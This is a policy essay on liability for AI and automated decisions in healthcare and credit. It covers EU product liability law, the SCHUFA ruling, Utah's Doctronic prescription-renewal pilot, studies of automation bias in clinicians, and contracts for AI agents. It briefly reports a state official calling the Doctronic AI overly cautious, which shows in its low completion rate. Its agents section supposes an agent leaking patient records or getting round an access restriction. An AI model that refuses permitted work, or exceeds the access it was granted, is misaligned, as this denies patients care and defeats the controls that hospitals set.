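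National laws can differ on the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

A clinic's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, but the patient's own fault can. A maker might argue that a patient was at fault for skipping the next screening. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period could matter for a disease that takes years to destroy sight.

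### Who can use the new rules

The Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The old law continues to apply to earlier products, including devices already in use in clinics.

Each member state also has to pass its own law by 9 December, and patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while another 12 states had drafts. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. By 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill before parliament. Patients in states that miss the deadline may have to rely on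 the old rules at first.

The kinds of loss covered are a more lasting limit. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Most of the people MiDAS falsely accused of fraud would have had no claim under rules like these, however obvious the defect.

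The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions. Because it dealt with fault under national law rather than with defective products, it might have helped some people with purely financial losses. In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records the formal withdrawal in October 2025.

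The argument has since revived. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. The Product Liability Directive offers little help with such harm, since a maker can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

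### When a credit score is the decision

A court in the EU has also treated the producer of an automated score as the party that makes the decision, even though another company acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused credit to a person identified as OQ because of such a score. OQ asked SCHUFA how the score worked, and went to court when the data protection authority in Hesse would not intervene.

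Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The credit agency SCHUFA automatically produced a credit score for OQ, a loan applicant, but it was the lender that refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had to ask the lender to explain a score whose workings lenders do not usually know.

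In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. The credit agency itself therefore has to comply with the article, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*.

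The ruling supports holding makers responsible because it attributes a refusal of credit to the agency whose score settled it, even if an employee signs the refusal. The same reasoning fits a retinal device whose negative result sends a patient home, although the court dealt only with credit.

The ruling is still about data protection, and it did not award OQ compensation or find the score inaccurate. Scoring remains lawful under certain conditions, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption applied. Under the test, the agency's duties also depend on how its customers use the score. If one lender follows the score and another weighs it against income and savings, the same score may count as a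 decision only in the first case.

### Deterrence and contracts

Makers may respond to liability by keeping useful systems off the market. The seriousness of this objection depends on which errors they have to pay for. At 87% sensitivity, the hypothetical device that screens 200,000 people finds 17,400 cases and misses 2,600. If one in 20 of the people it misses loses their sight, that is 130 people. Compensating each of them $300,000 would cost $39 million, or $195 for every person screened. That charge could make a cheap test unaffordable. If the test were then withdrawn and nobody else examined the 17,400 people it would have found, another 870 people would lose their sight, assuming the same one-in-20 rate.

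Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison works for a system that injures someone who would otherwise have been safe, but less well for a screening test that misses a disease the patient already had, unless the false reassurance kept the patient from having another examination.

Liability for defects costs much less than liability for every miss. Ten people lose their sight because of the 10-point shortfall in the neglected group, and compensating them would cost $3 million, or $15 for each person screened. The presumption of causation could raise this to about $35 if all 23 patients in the group who lost their sight after a missed diagnosis recovered damages, including those whom a sound device would also have missed. That would still be a burden for a small company, but the maker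 could avoid it by testing the group or by excluding the group from the device's intended use. Excluding the group would protect the maker more reliably than it would protect patients, who would lose access to the test.

The other objection is that makers will use contracts to pass on the cost. The European Parliament and Council barred any contract term that limits or excludes the maker's liability to the injured person under the Directive. A maker also cannot rely on a narrow label alone, because the court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use. If the maker knows that clinics routinely use a different camera, a line in the manual may not be enough to avoid liability. This protects the patient more than a promise that covers only labelled use.

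Companies remain freer to divide the cost among themselves. Reed Smith advises businesses to review their contract terms on indemnities and on recovering compensation from one another. A maker could require a hospital to reimburse whatever the maker pays to patients. Patients would still receive the money, but much of the incentive to test would move to the hospital, which cannot change the training data or the threshold. A hospital with good information would demand a lower price or better evidence before agreeing to such a term, but one that has seen only the overall sensitivity of 87% cannot know that it is agreeing to pay for errors where sensitivity is only 77%.

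## The case for keeping a person answerable for each decision

If a hospital agrees to repay the maker of an automated system for errors, the patient has two organisations to pursue, and possibly nobody in either has looked at her case. Under the older arrangement, a named professional examined her, or was supposed to. The argument for keeping that arrangement is that such a person can do things a design team cannot.

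Designers can prepare only for the errors they think of, whereas a reviewer can use facts that never reached the system. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. Someone on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription, and the drug could then cause dangerous bleeding. A doctor who hears about stomach pain can follow it up even if no designer thought to ask about it. Similarly, a clerk who telephoned a Robodebt claimant might have learned that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

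The patient can also ask a person for reasons. Someone who examined her can say what they noticed and why they did not order another test. If the answer is poor, a licensing board can act. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises a JAMA Internal Medicine article by Jaiswal and colleagues that describes this short line of responsibility. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can hold a named clinician responsible, and that clinician has a licence, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. The licence also gives the doctor a personal reason to refuse a bad instruction, which matters most when the institution wants the wrong answer, as in Robodebt.

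All these advantages depend on the reviewer actually examining the case and having some chance of seeing the error.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and many medical devices. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

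However, a person can oversee a system without reviewing every case. Article 14 requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For a screening device, a hospital could probably comply by using site-wide monitoring like Vara's.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending package, also postponed the duty and the other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

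Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, comes closer to guaranteeing that a person is involved in each decision. It allows a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Solely automated decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

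Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's restrictions on solely automated decisions. It allows most of them, provided that people receive information about the decisions, can obtain human intervention and can contest the outcome. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, and treats a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

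A right to demand human intervention helps people who know that something has gone wrong. An applicant refused a loan knows about the refusal, but a patient with a false negative has no reason to contest what looks like good news. Her result will therefore go unreviewed unless someone checks it before it takes effect.

The word "solely" also limits these GDPR protections. Wilson and colleagues point out that a system with some human involvement can fall outside them altogether, so an organisation may benefit from adding a reviewer who does very little. The SCHUFA ruling limits this loophole for credit scores, but outsiders can seldom see how strongly a lender's employee relied on a score.

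### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the removal, in stages, of the human reviewer from prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and then either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

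State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the pilot needed a waiver. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division agreed not to take enforcement action over the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The division also exempted the company from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, although privacy law still applies.

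Under another clause, the division will not pursue a Doctronic doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the doctor's only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber" and the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The prescription therefore carries a doctor's name, but the doctor's licence is not at risk for it. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it also removes the sanction that makes naming a doctor useful.

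The agreement withdraws doctors' review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each decision after the system has made it.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with quarterly analyses of the cases that the system escalated.

Nonalgorithmic describes the first two limits as applying to each group of medicines, which would keep doctors involved for much longer. In every phase, pharmacists can refer a renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor.

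Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Insurance helps a patient only if she can first establish a claim. The agreement preserves all her legal remedies against the company, but Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello also raises concern that the terms disclaim liability for harm. Courts have not yet settled how such claims would fare.

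On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They wrote that each refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Its main reason was that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That answers the worry about April, but the board also objected to where the programme was heading, and the pilot is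 meant to test whether the state can withdraw that review. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, wanted the state to suspend and redesign the programme, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The doctors' objection has two weaknesses. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping refills, as the pro-AI Cicero Institute told Perrone. Patients also do not always get the careful reassessment the board describes. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. If that is right, it is fairer to compare the AI with a clinician who quickly signs a renewal without such contact. Most Utah counties are also short of primary care doctors, and some patients who cannot get a renewal will stop taking their medicine.

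Even a hurried doctor, however, may have the patient's chart. Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials showing that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Yet some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. The system asks patients whether they have had the tests, which is a weaker check than reading the results. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to existing health records a condition of the pilot.

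About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. By July the state had taken several medicines off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Doctors were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to automate the process fully soon.

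From January to September the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, had earlier called the system overly cautious, which fits the low completion rate. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI about safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2 in 100. In the third phase, at least nine in ten such cases would fall outside the monthly sample.

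The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors initially agreed with the AI in 91% of cases, and that agreement reached 97% after a second review. The second review therefore apparently resolved about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favour. Either the first doctors were often wrong to object, or the second reviewers were too ready to side with the AI. Agreement rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can the absence of reported harm, since a patient who stays on the wrong dose may not notice for a long time.

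By November, 10 volunteer clinicians were reviewing the results for the state. Utah had widened the experiment in October, with additions that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne system can issue first prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

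### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The Utah board and the state officials who rebuffed it agreed that a doctor who checks the AI's work makes patients safer. Experimenters have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where all the advice was sound, the faulty advice lowered scores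 by about 28 points on the other three. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had more training in AI than most reviewers get.

Pathologists did much better in an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed, so comparing the two figures does not show how much deciding first helps.

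Older studies found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced readers. The study compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. But even the best group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, which is close to the 40% catch rate assumed earlier for the invented clinic network.

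In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and X-rays. The clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI advice, was 73%. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the model, which should have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Explanations are a common remedy for automation bias, but they did little to reduce it in this experiment.

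Errors were far more frequent in all these experiments than they would be with a good device. In practice, a reviewer might approve hundreds of correct outputs before seeing a wrong one, which probably makes it harder to stay alert. But a clinician responsible for a real patient may take more care than a volunteer in a study.

Reviewers can also lose the skill that qualifies them to review. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed. If doctors did lose skill, a human check becomes less valuable the longer the system is in use, and a reviewer's catch rate measured at launch will overstate the protection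 later.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. This comparison is demanding, because a doctor with AI may outperform a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone, but it is the relevant one for deciding whether to remove the reviewer. It suggests that human review is most useful while the machine is mediocre and may make decisions worse once the machine is good.

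### Blame without control

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be blamed for the ones they miss. Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it.

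One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. They stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts centred on pilot error leave out the aircraft's design, which meant they had to take control at the worst moment.

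The law can distribute blame in the same way, as it did after an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene, a task people are known to do badly.

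In medicine, Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that makers use the clinician's review to shift risk from their products to users. Makers often do not say whether the clinician should rely on the output or assess the patient independently first, so a clinician who relied on it can later be accused of not checking. Hardian advises companies that sell more autonomous products, which gives it a reason to argue against clinician review, but the ambiguity it describes is real.

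In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court case, the family of a patient who had died sued over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement, which patients never see, left final medical decisions to doctors. But a doctor really makes the final decision only if they have a practical way to find what the software missed, and a contract cannot give them one. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the clause would not bind the patient, but a maker could still argue that a tool designed only to advise doctors is not defective merely because a doctor followed its advice.

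The threat of a lawsuit may also make doctors worse reviewers. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, and 73% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. The participants read short descriptions instead of hearing evidence as a jury would, and the study covered only disagreements in which the radiologist turned out to be wrong. But doctors can't know in advance when they will be wrong, so those who want to avoid being sued have a reason to accept every positive finding. If they do so, the patient loses the independent judgement that the review was supposed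 to provide.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended, Bettelheim reports. It wants responsibility to fall on makers and vendors, and on health systems that require doctors to use a particular product. The association has also warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The two positions are compatible, since doctors can reasonably refuse to answer for errors they could not have seen. But if the protection also covered errors a careful doctor would have caught, patients would have a named reviewer with little at stake, much like Utah's named prescriber.

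### When review protects the patient

The pathologists who formed their own view first, and the clinicians in Vaccaro's review who knew more than the machine, were in a good position to correct it. A doctor in Utah who reviews only the patient's answers to the chatbot, with the recommendation already on the screen, would find this difficult. If the patient didn't mention an abnormal blood test, the doctor won't know about it either. Giving that doctor the laboratory results would probably improve safety more than adding a second doctor who sees only the questionnaire.

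Time and authority matter as much as information. A doctor who has 30 seconds for each renewal, or who has to justify refusals to a manager but not approvals, will approve nearly everything. In the records, such a doctor looks the same as one who examined each case and found nothing wrong. Unless the organisation tests its reviewers, a reviewer's signature mainly determines whom patients will blame. It can test them as the experimenters did, by inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops and how many correct outputs the reviewer makes worse.

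It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for the errors they could have found with the information, time and authority they had. A doctor who ignores an abnormal blood test on the screen should answer for it, and lose her licence if necessary. If the result was never on the screen, whoever designed the review is at fault. That may be the system's maker, but it is often the clinic or agency that decided how many cases each reviewer would handle and what they would see.

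## The case for holding the deploying organisation, or all parties, responsible

The main reason to hold deployers responsible for automated decisions is that they control which software is used and how. A clinic chooses the product, decides which patients to use it on and can switch it off. If it allows its doctors 30 seconds for each renewal, it creates a risk that the software's maker can do nothing about. But the clinic does not control the training data, so the same reasoning leads to a more general rule that responsibility for each risk should go to whoever can most easily discover and reduce it.

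The rule comes from the economics of accidents. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. He and Jon Hirschoff later proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. With medical software, the party that knows about a problem is often not the one that can fix it. A hospital may notice that a device does badly on some of its patients but cannot retrain it, while the maker could retrain it but may never hear of the problem.

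The American Medical Association holds a version of this view. According to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, the association wants to hold accountable the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

### Data, scanners and labels

If a retinal device misses too many people from one ethnic group because the training set contained few of them, the maker should be held responsible, since it knows what was in the training set or could find out. A clinic would struggle to detect the problem. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people a year, a tenth of them belong to the group, and a tenth of those have the disease. It would see 10 relevant patients a year and need ten years to reach the 100 cases that a useful study requires. An eye specialist would also have to examine the people whom the device had cleared.

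When nobody has tested the software on a hospital's scanner, the hospital may be better placed to notice than the maker, because it knows which scanner it owns and the maker may not. Software can perform differently from one site to another, and the cheapest precaution is for the hospital to check whether the label covers its equipment. If it does not, someone has to run a test, and the cost depends on how many hospitals share the problem. Suppose 300 hospitals buy the software, they use ten scanner models between them, and a test on one model costs $40,000. The maker can test all ten models for $400,000, whereas separate tests at every hospital would cost $12 million. But if one hospital has an old scanner with unusual settings, testing it helps no other hospital, so that hospital should either pay for the test or not use the software. A maker that promises good results on "any standard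 scanner" on its label has less excuse, because it invited the hospital to skip the check.

When a device is used outside its label, the person or clinic that chose to use it that way is usually responsible. A doctor who uses IDx-DR to reassure a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy is responsible because the diagnosis is in the chart and the mistake is easy to avoid. If the clinic told its staff to screen everyone with diabetes, the clinic is responsible instead. The maker would share responsibility if its sales staff had encouraged the practice.

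### What a deployer owes its patients

Courts in some American states already hold hospitals to duties separate from those of their doctors. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed these as keeping facilities and equipment safe, choosing competent doctors, overseeing the people who practise there, and adopting adequate rules. Such duties could easily extend from checking a new surgeon's record to checking how a diagnostic system performs on the hospital's own patients. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested to Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

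Local testing would be the most demanding of these duties. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centres, credits careful local validation and continued monitoring for the Cleveland Clinic's results with a sepsis alert system. The system identified 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. According to the guide, hospitals more often rely on the vendor's accuracy figures and discover from patient outcomes that the figures do not hold locally.

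The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that uses the system on images from an unsuitable scanner could breach that duty. The Act does not require every deployer to run its own validation study. For medical devices, these rules do not apply until August 2028.

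A full testing duty would also be hard on small clinics. A large hospital group could afford a $350,000 study like the one considered earlier for the maker, but a rural clinic could not, and its patients may have no other way to get their eyes examined. Clinics with the same camera and similar patients could share one study. A clinic that cannot join such a study could at least confirm that its equipment and patients match those in the maker's trial, and ask for the results if they are not on the label.

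Hospitals can also face criticism for not using a good system. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. A rule that made deployers pay for every error by the system but ignored the errors they made without it would give them a reason to keep the worse method.

Even if a hospital has a clear duty, nobody inside it may be in charge. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people involved with clinical AI in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Interviewees often described purchasing as opaque and hard to reconstruct, even for those who took part. Legal, IT security and data protection units had a lot of influence, but hospitals did not always make anyone accountable for the whole process. Some hospitals kept clinicians out of early decisions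 to save their time. One radiologist described a constant exchange between purchasing staff, the IT department, suppliers and radiologists about who still needed to do what.

The formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, in Germany, so it may describe Rostock better than the other sites. Colleagues elsewhere compared the Rostock material with their own findings. Still, a test could plausibly be missed in such a hospital. A radiologist who first encounters the software after its purchase may assume that the IT department or the manufacturer has tested it on the hospital's scanners, while the IT department assumes that the radiologists have. A hospital can prevent this by naming one person who must sign off the local evidence before anyone uses the system on patients.

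### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm from clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between the software and the patient when they do not control much of its development and deployment. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework builds on the association's earlier guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. The policy the AMA adopted in November adds specific demands.

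The AMA wants legal protection for physicians who use a product as intended, which would leave them responsible for off-label use. It gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. But Curtis, a speaker at an AMA panel, said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. Curtis also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and cannot do, because physicians would otherwise be responsible for risks they could not see.

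Bettelheim reports that the November policy calls for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Insurance would protect patients if a small maker ran out of money, and it would also give makers a reason to test their products if insurers charged more for poorly tested ones. Once a maker has disclosed to a hospital that sensitivity is 77% in one group of patients, the hospital is best placed to act. It can send those patients to a specialist instead, and it shares the blame if it does not.

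The policy would also make health systems, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors answer for harmful errors in products whose use they require. This is sensible, because a doctor who may not refuse a tool has no control over whether its errors reach patients. But a hospital can compel use without a written mandate. If it schedules twice as many scans per radiologist because the software is fast, the radiologists have to rely on the software. A rule limited to formal mandates would not cover this and might encourage hospitals to compel use informally.

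Under the framework, physicians using a fully autonomous system have little to do beyond choosing suitable patients and acting on the results, so nearly all the responsibility falls on the developer and the deploying organisation.

### What each group stands to gain

The AMA presented its framework as a way to protect patients and support trustworthy innovation, but it also represents the physicians whose liability the framework would limit. AMA's *White House AI Action Plan* states that the association supports efforts to limit physicians' liability for AI errors and performance problems. An earlier AMA issue brief listed physician liability as one of its three priorities for state AI policy. The association also opposed a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms. According to AMA material, the final version requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify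 and reduce such harm.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has an interest in who is held liable, but that does not make it wrong. Neither a physician nor a small clinic can detect a shortfall in one ethnic group from their own patients. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, took a much stricter line on physicians in 2024. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, understood its principles to mean that the physician should be solely liable for harm, and objected that liability should be shared. He told TechNation that the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology would often be best able to reduce the risk. He was right about faults in training data and hospital equipment.

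Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because the systems are often too opaque for hospitals to identify flaws. This is a good argument when the fault is in the training data, but a weaker one when a hospital changes its scanner or its patients change, since the maker cannot see this unless the hospital reports it. The maker also can't monitor results across many sites unless hospitals share them.

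AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring rules that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A uniform rule could waste money on software that does little harm when it fails. But an autonomous screening device can do more harm, because a false negative may go unnoticed for years, so AdvaMed's argument from risk would support strict monitoring of such devices.

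### Indemnity clauses

Contracts can undo any division of responsibility through indemnity clauses, which oblige one party to pay the cost of claims against another. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets these clauses in vendors' contracts. KevinMD's opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) criticises terms that leave clinicians with all the risk of a model's mistakes. It calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification" from the vendor.

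An indemnity can be fair, for example when it makes a hospital reimburse the maker for claims that result from using a scanner the product's label excludes. A clause that covers every claim is harmful because it also makes the hospital pay for faults in training data it cannot change. The law could therefore enforce indemnities only for faults within the buyer's control. The hospital and the maker would still argue about which kind of fault had occurred, but only after the patient had received her money.

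Buyers can also negotiate. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises them to use a "buyer's market" to bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, help with monitoring, and the removal of disclaimers. A hospital chain may succeed, but a clinic with four doctors will probably have to accept the standard terms, which is a reason for the law to set some of them.

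### Agents

The disagreement is sharper over AI agents, which carry out tasks such as ordering tests or updating records on their own. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between many health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most US states the healthcare provider is currently liable if something goes wrong with an AI tool. Health systems worry in particular that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

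When a hospital uses a laboratory's AI agent, each organisation controls part of the risk. The laboratory trains the model and may change its behaviour with an update, while the hospital decides which records and systems the agent can reach. If a hospital gives a scheduling agent access to every patient's full record and the agent leaks it, the hospital could have prevented most of the harm by restricting access. If the agent gets round a restriction that the hospital set up properly, the laboratory is better placed to prevent a repeat. An investigator needs a log of what the hospital permitted and what the agent did to tell these cases apart, so any contract for agents should specify who keeps it.

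Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability. He took Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept part of the risk, especially for partly autonomous uses.

### When faults combine

Assigning each fault to the best-placed party works less well when two faults combine. Suppose the retinal device normally misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease. It misses 18 in the neglected ethnic group, and also 18 when a clinic uses an untested camera. When a clinic uses that camera on members of that group, the device misses 33.

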